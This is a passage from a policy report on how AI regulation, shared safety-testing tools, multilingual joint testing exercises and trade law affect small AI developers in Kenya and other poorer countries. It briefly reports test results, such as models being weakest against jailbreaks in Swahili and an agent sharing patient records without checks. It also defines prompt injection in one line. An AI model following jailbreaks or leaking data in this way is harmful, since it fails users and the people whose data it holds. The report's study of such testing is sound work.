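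The two approaches treat four hypothetical companies in Kenya very differently:

| Company | Full exemption by size | Duties by risk | Duties by risk, lighter for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bookkeeping tool, 10 staff | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Local credit-scoring product, 10 staff | Exempt | Full duties | Short form, low fees, capped fines |
| Large bank's own lending model | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
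| Foreign bookkeeping software, 10,000 staff | Full duties | Exempt | Exempt |

Size has one advantage for a weak regulator, because an official can read it off a tax return, while assessing risk takes judgement. That advantage shrinks if the law lists a few high-risk uses, such as lending, hiring and diagnosis. The law could also count the people a system makes decisions about, which measures potential harm much better than the firm's number of employees does.

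A country with many small deployers and no frontier developer would therefore do better to use risk to decide which firms the law covers, and size only to decide how they comply. Brazil's privacy regulation comes close to this, but it withdraws the lighter treatment from small firms whose processing is high-risk, even though a short form and low fees would save those firms the most. Size limits should reflect local incomes, and a growing firm should take on new duties in stages. If the duties cost $50,000, a firm with a 20% margin needs $250,000 in extra sales to cover them, and splitting them into two $25,000 stages would reduce that to $125,000 per stage.

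A low-capacity jurisdiction does not need special frontier AI rules for small firms if its law has a high compute threshold and a revenue test like California's.

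## Shared testing facilities and tools

An exemption cuts a small firm's costs by removing a duty. Sharing keeps the duty and spreads its cost over more firms. Suppose the whole of the fixed compliance cost, *F*, goes on building a test suite, meaning a set of test questions with rules for grading the answers, and running the suite costs each user *v*. If *n* firms split the building cost equally, each pays

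*F*/*n* + *v*

A hypothetical suite for testing the safety of AI products in Swahili might cost $500,000 to build. A developer that built it alone would need $2.5 million in sales to cover the cost at the 20% margin used earlier. If twenty developers shared it, each would pay $25,000 before running costs and would need $125,000 in sales to cover that. The savings from each additional developer shrink as the group grows. A second developer would reduce the first developer's share by $250,000, but a twenty-first would reduce each of the other twenty shares by only about $1,200.

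Developers may still fail to share, because each would rather wait for a rival to pay for the suite and then use it. Governments and donors can avoid this problem by paying for the suite and giving it away, so that each firm pays only *v*. A foreign incumbent can use the free suite too, but having to pay $500,000 would not have kept a company with $10 billion in sales out of a market it wanted.

A published suite also becomes less reliable over time, because its questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a model trained on the answers may score well without being safe. If the Swahili suite needed replacing every two years, the twenty users would each pay $12,500 a year for as long as they stayed in business.

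### Free tools and who can use them

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes Moonshot. Both are open-source programs that put test questions to a model and score its answers. A developer in Nairobi can download either without asking permission. Without such a program, a small team would have to write its own before it could test models at scale, which Dias describes as extremely time-consuming.

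Singapore also publishes voluntary guidance on what to test. Schwab and colleagues list its AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models. Together with other Singaporean guidance, these cover red-teaming, data security and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the system will read.

The institutes are less accessible than their software. The UK institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, so a start-up with a lending product can use Inspect but can't expect the institute's staff to test the product. Eleven jurisdictions in the mapping, including India, have an evaluation body, but only the EU has given its body the power to act on its findings. A small developer therefore has little to fear from the other ten bodies, but passing their tests doesn't give it legal clearance either.

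Free software also lets outsiders build more free tests. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues used Inspect to build the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). They took 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks and grouped them under the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Because models may have memorised the published items, the team varied each one in four ways and placed it in a simulated workplace scenario. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the team counted only a model's worst answer to each item instead of its average.

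A local developer can use the index to check a model before building on it. In the published snapshot, where higher scores are safer, Anthropic scored 74 and OpenAI 68, while Meta (34), DeepSeek (32) and Mistral (18) scored lowest. Those three have all released open-weight models, so some models that are cheap to adapt may leave the developer with more of the safety work. However, the Chinese company Z.ai also releases open-weight models and scored 59.

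The index is much less useful as proof of compliance. Emmerson and colleagues warn that it is not a complete measure of legal compliance, and that evaluation costs limit how many harms they can cover. Only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what a score does not represent. The index also does not help a start-up that needs to know whether its credit-scoring product treats women fairly.

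#### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on the rules. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, which SMEs can generally join for free. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines but remains liable for any damage. SMEs with an office or branch in the EU get priority, so a start-up based only in Nairobi would be admitted after them.

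The cost-sharing formula doesn't apply to sandboxes, because supervising twenty firms takes officials roughly twenty times as long as supervising one. If each firm needs two months of an official's time, a ministry with three people working on AI could supervise at most eighteen firms a year, even if they did nothing else. A sandbox that small helps the chosen firms compete against local rivals as well as foreign incumbents.

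### Joint tests in Swahili and other languages

Governments have also shared the work of building tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Dias counts Kenya as its only member from a developing country. The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024, according to UK AISI, the British institute. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that members ran one model on both Moonshot and Inspect to start a discussion about making the two work together.

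The next two exercises included Swahili. The second tested how models answer harmful questions (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The third tested agents that could use simulated tools, such as email or a bank account (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

| | Second exercise: answers | Third exercise: agents |
|---|---|---|
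| Languages | Ten, including Swahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu | Nine, including Swahili, Hindi, Farsi and Telugu |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model |
| Material | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Acceptable results, average of all languages | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
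| Acceptable results in Swahili | About 50% on jailbreaks for at least one model | 51% and 20% |
| How often automated graders disagreed with people in Swahili | 5% or less | 38% and 42% |

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, and each institute's annotators checked the grades in the languages it covered. Models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so a Kenyan developer's choice of model can greatly affect how safe its product is.

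The institutes put the prompts on Moonshot for anyone to use. Part of the hypothetical $500,000 Swahili suite therefore already exists, and a Kenyan start-up pays nothing to build that part. Indian developers also benefit because the prompts include a Telugu set, even though India did not participate.

However, the work on BharatBBQ showed that translation alone doesn't make a good test. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for copying, which made the request sound more innocent. Vij and colleagues also relied on a single run per language and had only a few reviewers in most languages.

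The third exercise took more work to prepare because the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks involving phishing and impersonation. In Swahili, the large closed model passed 79 of the 156 tasks and the smaller open-weight model passed 31. Even the better model complied with a request to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. Not every failure was dangerous, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use a tool.

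Automated grading makes large tests cheap, but its grades differed from human grades on about two fifths of the Swahili agent tasks, so a developer would need a Swahili speaker to check the results. At fifteen minutes a task, checking 156 tasks would take about five working days, or €400 at the Nairobi wage assumed earlier. A funded start-up could easily afford this, as long as someone else has already written the tasks.

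### Budgets in rich and poor countries

Rich governments have paid for most of these tools. Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The 2025 figures were $82 million for the American institute, $65 million for the British, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for the Canadian. Britain's allocation is about 94 cents per resident, and India's is about a seventh of a cent.

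India's $2 million would buy test suites in four of its 22 official languages, at $500,000 each, and leave nothing for staff. Brazil's money would go further because most Brazilians speak Portuguese.

These comparisons are rough because the Indian and Brazilian figures cover trust and safety in general, while the others are for institutes that test frontier models and pay rich-country salaries. Published budgets also conflict. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget of the new institutes at $10 million. If that average covers the network's eleven members, their budgets total $110 million, less than half of what Dias reports for four institutes.

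The shortage results partly from how governments choose to spend AI money. India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion, roughly 600 times the $2 million for trust and safety. Brazil's national plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, of which under $21 million (less than 0.5%) goes to oversight and governance.

Neither country needs to match the British budget, because Inspect is free to copy. Their money would do the most good if spent on tests in local languages for the products that local people use, because nobody abroad is likely to fund those tests.

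### Systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new institutes are wrong to focus on testing frontier models for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks while systems that already help decide who gets welfare, health care or credit in poorer countries go unchecked. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

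The paper's best example is a Latin American government's model that ranked 3.9 million children by risk so that caseworkers would know whom to help first. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, examined it in 2019 and 2020. The model's reported score was 0.94 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every at-risk child above every other child and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model actually predicted whether the state would separate a child from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. At the threshold for sending an alert, it missed 27% of the children who were separated.

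Applied to all 3.9 million children, those rates would mean about 11,700 separations. The model would flag the top 5%, or 195,000 children, including about 8,500 of the 11,700. Only one alert in 23 would be for a child whom the state later separated, and about 3,200 separated children would get no alert. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right that testing whether a chatbot will help build a weapon would not have found these faults, but they describe the institutes' work too narrowly. The network's own exercises covered fraud and leaked personal data, which are everyday risks for a bank or clinic in Nairobi. These exercises answer the criticism only in part, because the institutes tested models with simulated tools and not a product that a Kenyan lender or hospital was using. Eticas sells audits, and its paper asks funders to require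 them. That is a reason for some caution about its diagnosis, but not for doubting that the audits are missing.

If auditors are scarce because nobody has to hire them, free tools may have few users. With only three developers sharing the Swahili suite, each would pay $167,000 instead of $25,000. A legal duty to test could therefore lower each firm's cost by bringing in more firms to share it, although some of those firms would have preferred not to test at all.

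### What free software leaves unpaid

Testing software reduces only a small part of the costs in the European estimate for one high-risk system. With staff at Nairobi wages, the estimate came to €32,900, including about €1,800 for the start-up's own staff to test accuracy, robustness and security. If Inspect or Moonshot halved that staff time, the start-up would save about €900, or less than 3% of the total. The software is worth more to a firm that needs Swahili tests, which the European estimate doesn't include.

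A firm that runs its own model also needs computing power. Dias estimates that testing a medium to large model takes at least four to eight powerful chips, and that renting them from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month. A team with a small model would pay near the bottom of that range, if it can get the chips.

Local data are harder to share. A lender needs to know how its product treats its own borrowers, and no public test suite contains their records. It has to collect repayment histories, check them for gaps and protect borrowers' privacy before the free software is of any use. Someone on staff then has to notice when a good overall score hides a bad one, as the 0.94 did.

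A lawyer must then decide whether the tests meet the legal duty. Moonshot's results can show that a product refused 95% of harmful requests, but not whether that rate is enough to comply.

### Recognising test results

Free software doesn't reduce outside fees, the largest part of the Nairobi bill, but mutual recognition can. Under mutual recognition, countries accept test results or certificates from approved bodies in each other's territory, so a firm pays for one examination instead of one per country.

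If the start-up sold in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda, and each country required its own examination at the European price of €18,200, the four examinations would cost €72,800. With mutual recognition, the start-up would pay for only one and save €54,600, as much as it would earn on €273,000 of sales at a 20% margin. An agreement among the four regulators would save this firm about sixty times the €900 it would save by using free testing software.

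Countries will find it difficult to recognize each other's test results until they define what counts as a pass. For example, a Ugandan regulator can't accept a pass from Kenya if neither country has defined one. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on evaluation name a kind of test without giving a benchmark or a pass mark.

The results must also be reliable. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 51% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a product could pass in one country and fail in another by chance. In the second joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed about the same answers, and some changed their judgments on a second look. The network took a sensible early step in 2024 when it ran one model on both Moonshot and Inspect, because regulators need to know whether the choice of testing program affects the result.

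Regulators also have to trust whoever ran the test, which is why national bodies accredit laboratories and auditors by checking that they are competent. For ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that almost all the recognised accreditation bodies and the certifiers they have approved are in rich countries. India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its rules. A certified firm may still have a faulty product, because the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not how any particular system behaves.

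The AI bills in Kenya and Nigeria would each have a regulator accredit auditors, and Brazil's would allow regulators to do so. This could create local competitors to the European firms. But Dias warns that overly demanding professional standards could drive local testers out of business, since many lack internationally recognised credentials. The start-up would then keep paying European prices.

Recognition can favour incumbents if it goes only one way. If Kenya accepted European certificates but Europe didn't accept Kenyan ones, a European company could enter Kenya with its existing certificate, while a Kenyan company would have to pay for a second examination to sell in Europe. Kenya would also be relying on tests that may never have used Swahili. Kenya could instead accept foreign results for general safety and ask every supplier, foreign or local, to add a short Swahili test from a free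 public suite. Trade law affects how far a country can go in requiring its own tests.

### Evidence of savings

The closest thing to a trial of cost-sharing in poorer countries is a set of thirteen assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ, the German development agency, between 2022 and 2026. They assessed systems including a landslide warning model in Rwanda, a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. The partners published their templates and question sets, so a new team pays only to apply the method. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that each assessment makes the next one cheaper and that all the budgets were modest, but they don't give figures.

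The developers who took part got useful advice, such as to anonymise farmers' records before releasing them, but no certificate, advantage in public contracts or credit with a regulator. A start-up that later had to comply with a testing law might therefore have to pay for the same work again.

Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot matched 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing firms. Dias's account describes what the participants learned about testing whole products instead of models, but not what any of them saved. The joint exercises didn't measure savings either. The shared software that Kapoor and colleagues built produced the clearest time saving, but they were running a large research project, not seeking approval for a product.

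The claim that sharing saves small developers money rests mostly on arithmetic. GIZ could test this by recording the staff hours and outside fees for each new assessment, and comparing teams that start from the published templates with teams that start from scratch. Regulators could report how much of that work they would accept without making the firm repeat it, since this matters most for market entry.

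## Safety rules as trade barriers

Suppose Kenya required every supplier of lending software, foreign or local, to pass a short test in Swahili. An American supplier might call the test a trade barrier, and a Kenyan start-up hoping to sell in Germany might call the EU's AI Act one. A technical barrier to trade is any product rule, standard or test procedure that hinders imports, whatever its purpose. Critics of safety rules use the idea to make three different claims:

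- Rich countries' rules shut out exporters from poor countries. The start-up loses customers in Germany but not necessarily in Nairobi.
- Poor countries copy rules that don't suit them. The start-up then bears the cost at home, where a foreign incumbent could gain from its absence.
- Poor countries' rules shut out foreign companies. In that case the start-up may gain and the incumbent has reason to complain.

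Only the claim about copied rules leads directly to entrenchment in a low-capacity jurisdiction.

### The World Trade Organization's test

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including Kenya, India and the EU, have signed the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. It allows governments to regulate products but restricts how they do so. Only a government can bring a case, so a start-up that objects to another country's rule must first persuade its own government to bring one.

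Among other things, Kenya's Swahili test would have to treat foreign products no worse than similar local ones. Giving everyone the same test would normally satisfy this, but letting local firms use a free public test while sending foreign firms to a paid laboratory would not.

The test would also need a legitimate aim. The agreement's open-ended list of legitimate aims includes national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety and the environment. Kenya could argue that protecting borrowers from a faulty model is also a legitimate aim.

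The test could not restrict trade more than necessary, given the harm that would follow if Kenya did nothing. WTO panels usually compare a rule with the alternatives, and the rule fails if another measure would protect borrowers equally well, restrict trade less and be practical for Kenya to run. Making a foreign company repeat all its safety tests in Nairobi would be hard to defend if Kenya had no reason to doubt the original results. Accepting those results and adding a Swahili test is much easier to defend, because tests in English can't show how a product treats Swahili speakers.

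A government must base its rule on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's aim. A rule that follows the standard and pursues one of the named aims is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Whoever writes the standards therefore has influence over national rules. The main international committee for AI standards, run jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was preparing 47 more. Few countries from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia take part in the committee.

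The agreement also offers developing countries some help. Other members must take account of their needs when writing rules, and must normally leave exporters at least six months to adapt. Developing countries need not follow international standards that don't suit their circumstances. But the duty to take account of their needs is weak. In a dispute over American meat labels, a WTO panel read it as requiring members to consider those needs, not to reach a particular result.

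### Whether AI is a product

The agreement covers goods, and much AI may not count as a good. Software inside a medical scanner crosses the border as part of a good. A credit-scoring program that a lender in Berlin uses over the internet looks more like a service, which comes under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Under that treaty, a country must treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own only in the sectors it has promised to open. Many members wrote those promises in the 1990s, so lawyers have to fit AI into categories that predate it.

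Even for goods, a rule counts as a technical regulation only if it applies to an identifiable product, sets out the product's characteristics and is mandatory. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, argues that the EU's AI Act qualifies. But much of the Act regulates how a firm works, such as how it manages risks and keeps records, rather than the characteristics of the finished product.

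WTO rulings on this point could support either side. In a case about seal products, the Appellate Body held that a rule on production methods counts only if the methods are closely enough connected to the product's characteristics. In Malaysia's later case over palm oil, a panel accepted that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a fuel. By the same reasoning, being "high-risk" could be a characteristic of an AI system, but no panel has ruled on an AI law.

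Soprana also finds potential conflict between the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, and both trade agreements. Bans restrict trade more than testing duties do, because a firm can't get a banned system approved by doing more paperwork. A ban may still be lawful if no milder measure would prevent the harm.

A ruling might not settle the dispute anyway. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have agreed on another way to decide it. In practice, the test matters mostly when governments argue with each other over a rule before it takes effect.

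### Complaints in Geneva and Washington

Those arguments take place in a WTO committee in Geneva, where members submit draft rules and question each other's. The EU submitted its draft AI Act in November 2021. China raised a formal concern in March 2022, objecting that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that regulators could demand access to source code. The EU replied that the definition had to be broad enough to cover future technology, and that regulators would need to give reasons before they could see any code. China later questioned the conformity assessments and the size of the fines.

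By June 2025, members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products, and about 50 had led to formal concerns. It is hard to tell from these counts how much trade the measures prevented. Governments settle many concerns in private, and the minutes seldom cover technical questions in depth. eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns* describes a committee session on one such question, the changing properties of digital products. Unlike the maker of a physical product such as a kettle, a developer can alter a model after it has passed a test and shipped.

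The United States has mostly complained outside the World Trade Organization. Each year the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists foreign trade barriers in its National Trade Estimate. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade group, welcomed the 2025 edition for naming the EU's AI Act. In December 2025, USTR accused the EU and some of its members of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

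The 2026 edition lists the AI Act again, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions. Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, St. Louis (2026) objects in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that USTR labels public-interest laws as barriers because large technology companies dislike them. She also reports that the five additional entries mostly concern support for local AI industries. Her examples are subsidies in Japan and preferences for domestic suppliers in Korean and Ecuadorian public contracts, none of which is a safety rule.

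*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) gives the fullest version of the American case against the AI Act. Of the twelve developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, seven are American and one is European. The Act bases fines on worldwide turnover, including turnover unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, when its AI business was running at about $13 billion a year. A 3% fine, the maximum for most breaches, would be $8.5 billion, or about two thirds of that AI revenue.

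Nagrath is right that the maximum fine can be far out of proportion to the product. But her figures on which companies pay mainly reflect American companies' share of the market. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, so American companies would bear most of the cost of almost any rule on chatbots. The Act imposes the same duties on a Chinese or French company for the same model. At the WTO, the United States would have to show that the threshold worsens American companies' position against European competitors without a good regulatory reason. Showing that American companies bear a large share of the cost would not be enough. The EU would answer that more powerful models pose greater risks.

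The complaint also gives some reason to doubt that safety rules entrench American incumbents, since a company that spends money and political effort fighting a rule probably doesn't expect the rule to help it dominate the market. The rules could still favor incumbents, because a large company can pay the most in dollars and the least as a share of sales. The International Center for Law & Economics told USTR that the Act costs major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. Even if Microsoft alone paid that much, it would be 0.04% of the company's revenue.

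### What happened to exporters of goods

The EU's duties for AI in credit scoring, recruitment and other listed uses do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe which exporters they exclude. Economists have long studied how product standards affect exporters of food and manufactured goods.

*The Cost of Compliance with Product Standards for Firms in Developing Countries* (Keith Maskus, Tsunehiro Otsuki and John Wilson, 2005) uses a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries. Meeting foreign standards required an average one-time investment of about $425,000 per firm, or 4.7% of value added (roughly sales minus bought-in materials and services). Each 1% increase in this investment also raised running costs by 0.06% to 0.13%, so doubling it would raise them by about 4% to 9%.

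Those costs are substantial but would not ruin the average firm in the survey. The average can hide a heavier burden on small exporters, which matter most for entry, because they may need much of the same equipment as large ones. A survey of existing firms also leaves out those that gave up before they started.

The best-known prediction of exclusion concerns aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on nuts and grain. In *Saving Two in a Billion* (2001), Otsuki, Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh examined EU plans for limits stricter than the international standard. They used trade between 15 European and nine African countries from 1989 to 1998 to estimate how exports varied with the strictness of the importer's limit. They predicted that African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe would be 64%, or $670 million, lower under the new limits than under the international standard. The new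 limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or about one death every two years in the EU's population at the time.

*Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?* (Bo Xiong and John Beghin, 2012) examined trade after Europe's aflatoxin limits took effect. Across several statistical methods, it found no significant effect on African groundnut exports, which were limited instead by how much African farmers could supply.

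The results don't completely contradict each other, because Xiong and Beghin studied only groundnuts, and failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there was none. Still, the predicted effect was large enough that it should have been visible. In terms of the entry condition, groundnut exporters seem to have been limited by something in *K*, their other costs and constraints, so a higher *F* changed little. The Kenyan senators who expected the AI bill to drive out developers made the same kind of prediction as Otsuki and colleagues, with far less data.

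Industry averages can also hide losses among small firms. Lionel Fontagné, Gianluca Orefice, Roberta Piermartini and Nadia Rocha followed individual French exporters in *Product Standards and Margins of Trade* (2015). To find rules that mattered to exporters, they used food-safety and plant-health measures that governments had challenged at the WTO. French firms became less likely to sell in a country that imposed such a measure, and those that stayed sold less there. Both effects were weaker for large firms. France is not a low-capacity jurisdiction, but small exporters in a country like Ghana are unlikely to cope better than French ones.

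In *Standards and Agro-Food Exports from Developing Countries* (2004), Steven Jaffee and Spencer Henson argued that strict food rules are a barrier for some exporters but prompt others to improve. Leading Kenyan vegetable exporters invested in better packing houses, hygiene and systems for tracing produce back to the farm to meet European demands. They also moved into washed and packaged vegetables, which sell for more than loose ones. The gains went to suppliers who had the money to prepare and did so early. The same rules can therefore raise a country's total exports while pushing out its weakest exporters, so total exports are a poor measure of how easily firms can enter the market.

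### Selling AI into the EU

The credit-scoring start-up in Nairobi would face a similar choice if a German lender wanted its product. By the earlier estimates, it would need €275,000 to €365,000 in European sales at a 20% margin to cover its first-year compliance costs.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documents and deals with regulators. If the representative charged €5,000 a year, the start-up would need another €25,000 in sales to cover the fee. A German competitor doesn't have this expense, so this requirement of the Act costs a foreign firm more than a local one. The EU can argue that its regulators need someone within reach because they would struggle to inspect an office in Nairobi.

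The Act applies to some firms that sell no software in Europe. If a company in Bengaluru uses its own AI system to screen job applications for a German employer, the results are used in the EU and the high-risk duties apply. A large Indian outsourcing company with forty European clients can divide the cost of one quality management system among them. If the system costs €60,000, that is €1,500 per client, while a start-up with a single client pays the full amount. The large Indian company is likely to benefit, so the rule could concentrate India's AI exports in fewer firms without giving a foreign incumbent control of the Indian market.

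Software exporters do have one advantage over groundnut exporters, who must meet the limit with every shipment. An AI developer pays mostly for a system and its documentation, and the same documentation works in all 27 EU countries. Without the Act, each country might have required its own examination. The credit-scoring start-up can now assess its product once.

The start-up also gets a file that it can show to customers elsewhere. This is the closest parallel to the Kenyan packing houses, and it fits what one practitioner told Dias: in poorer countries, mainly companies with international clients test their AI. But the vegetable exporters earned more for a packaged product, and nobody has yet measured whether customers pay more for documented AI. If they don't, the start-up will have little extra revenue to cover a large fixed cost.

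The AI Act affects competition in a Kenyan start-up's home market indirectly. It adds nothing to the cost of selling to a bank that operates only in Kenya. A start-up that stops selling in Europe can keep its Kenyan customers, although it will have less revenue to spend on its next product. The incumbent gains in Kenya only if losing European sales leaves the start-up with a worse or more expensive product.

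### Whether EU rules spread

European rules could still affect Nairobi even if no one there sells to Europe. When a large market sets a strict rule, global companies may follow it everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the AI Act will have this effect.

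Christoph (2026) doubts that companies will apply the EU's AI rules worldwide. Under the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems running elsewhere. With AI, a company can offer the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and Kenyan customers a two-page summary. But Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate model for each market would cost too much.

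The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU's requirements lead to changes in the model and arrive early enough. What matters is the cost of keeping two versions. Let *s* be what a company saves each year by using a lighter version outside the EU, and *c* the yearly cost of maintaining that version. The company keeps two versions only if

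*s* > *c*

Suppose a company would have to spend €5,000 a year per country to adapt and update its full European documentation for fifty other countries. Omitting the documentation would save €250,000 a year and cost almost nothing, so the company leaves it out. It has no such incentive to drop safety training, because once it has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and tested the result, training another model without the refusals would only add to its costs.

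So model-level safety work is likely to spread and paperwork is not, with some exceptions. If a safety measure makes a product slower or less popular, dropping it elsewhere increases sales, and *s* is no longer close to zero. Some measures, such as filters that screen a model's answers, are also easy to switch off by country. A company can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its Llama models that handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation.

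This would mostly help local developers. A start-up in Nairobi could build on a model that someone else had paid to make safer, with no increase in its own *F*. But it would not automatically receive the documents it needs to convince a hospital or a European customer, and if a foreign supplier limited modifications worldwide to comply with EU rules, the start-up would face those limits too.

#### Copying the law

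EU rules also spread when other legislatures adopt them, as Kenya's did for much of its data-protection law. The European Parliament encourages this for AI. In a resolution of 20 May, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), it called for the AI Act to serve as an international benchmark. It warned that diverging rules could split markets and raise trade costs, and proposed a WTO working group on AI. It also asked the European Commission to combine common standards with joint investment in affordable computing and testing facilities.

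The Parliament has a point about diverging rules, but common rules help only firms that sell in both places. Suppose Kenya has 100 AI start-ups with high-risk products, and five of them export to the EU. Basic duties like those in the EU's Act, without a quality management system, would cost each firm about €13,000 a year. Adding the quality management system would cost the 95 firms that sell only at home another €42,000 to €60,000 each in the first year, or €4 million to €5.7 million in total. The five exporters could save at most €65,000 a year by not having to follow separate Kenyan rules.

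Kenya could give the exporters that saving without imposing the cost on everyone else. Its law could set the lighter duties for all high-risk systems and accept a European file as proof that a firm has met them. Accepting the file would also help European companies entering Kenya, but the saving would be small relative to their global sales.

A copied law can also fall out of date. A country that adopted the 2024 text of the AI Act would have missed the relief for small firms that the EU added in July 2026. It would also have taken on duties that the EU later postponed because its standards weren't ready.

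Few jurisdictions have copied frontier duties so far. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that technology rules used to spread across borders while few politicians were paying attention, and that those conditions no longer hold. The claim that poor countries are importing unsuitable rules is therefore better supported for data protection and high-risk applications than for frontier safety.

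### Safety as an investment

Some researchers think the debate overstates the costs of safety by ignoring the economic benefits it can bring. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Brookings Institution, 2025) that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America should treat safety and security as a condition for lasting innovation. They reason that failures are expensive, people adopt technology they trust, and clear rules attract investors.

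Their strongest example of an expensive failure is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government, which they say cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They also say cybercrime cost Africa "10%" of its GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion, but this is wrong. Africa's GDP was then about $2.7 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be roughly 0.15%.

Their example of trust is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users. M-PESA did transform payments in Kenya, but it is a doubtful argument for strict duties before launch. The central bank let the telecoms company Safaricom start the service in 2007 while it supervised the risks, and detailed regulations came years later. Trust can make a service grow quickly, but it can also entrench the service's owner, and Safaricom still has about nine tenths of the market.

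Wiaterek and colleagues also contrast the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of including safety in its assistance with nuclear technology. The contrast supports checking whether a technology suits local conditions before spending heavily on it. It applies less to a ten-person software company, whose product can fail and be replaced within a month.

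The argument is persuasive for countries, but it doesn't settle who should pay for testing. If testing prevents an attack on a hospital, patients and taxpayers benefit, while the developer pays for the test and recovers the cost only if it brings in enough extra sales. Wiaterek and colleagues measure neither those sales nor any other effect of AI safety spending. Where the public gains and the developer doesn't, their reasoning supports publicly funded testing better than it supports requiring each firm to pay for its own.

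### Rules that keep foreign companies out

A government could use safety rules to give local developers room to grow. A test that only Kenya requires might cost a foreign company more than it earns there, and the company might leave. In *Let's Try Next Door* (2018), Fontagné and Orefice found that when a country introduced a restrictive technical rule, French exporters that sold in several countries were the most likely to abandon that market, because they could sell elsewhere.

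Local developers would gain only if they could offer a substitute for the departing company's product. A Kenyan company with its own model for recognising crop diseases might take over the departing company's customers, but a Kenyan company whose product runs on the departing company's model would lose its supplier. The rule would also fail the WTO's test if Kenya's real purpose was to favour local firms, assuming the agreement covers the product. Open support for local developers, such as a grant, is easier to limit and evaluate than a safety test that is also meant to favour them.

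The larger risk may be retaliation. Dias points out that the AI Act's duties on foreign companies drew tariff threats, and that most developing countries lack the economic or political weight to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. She argues that this could discourage governments from requiring AI testing at all.

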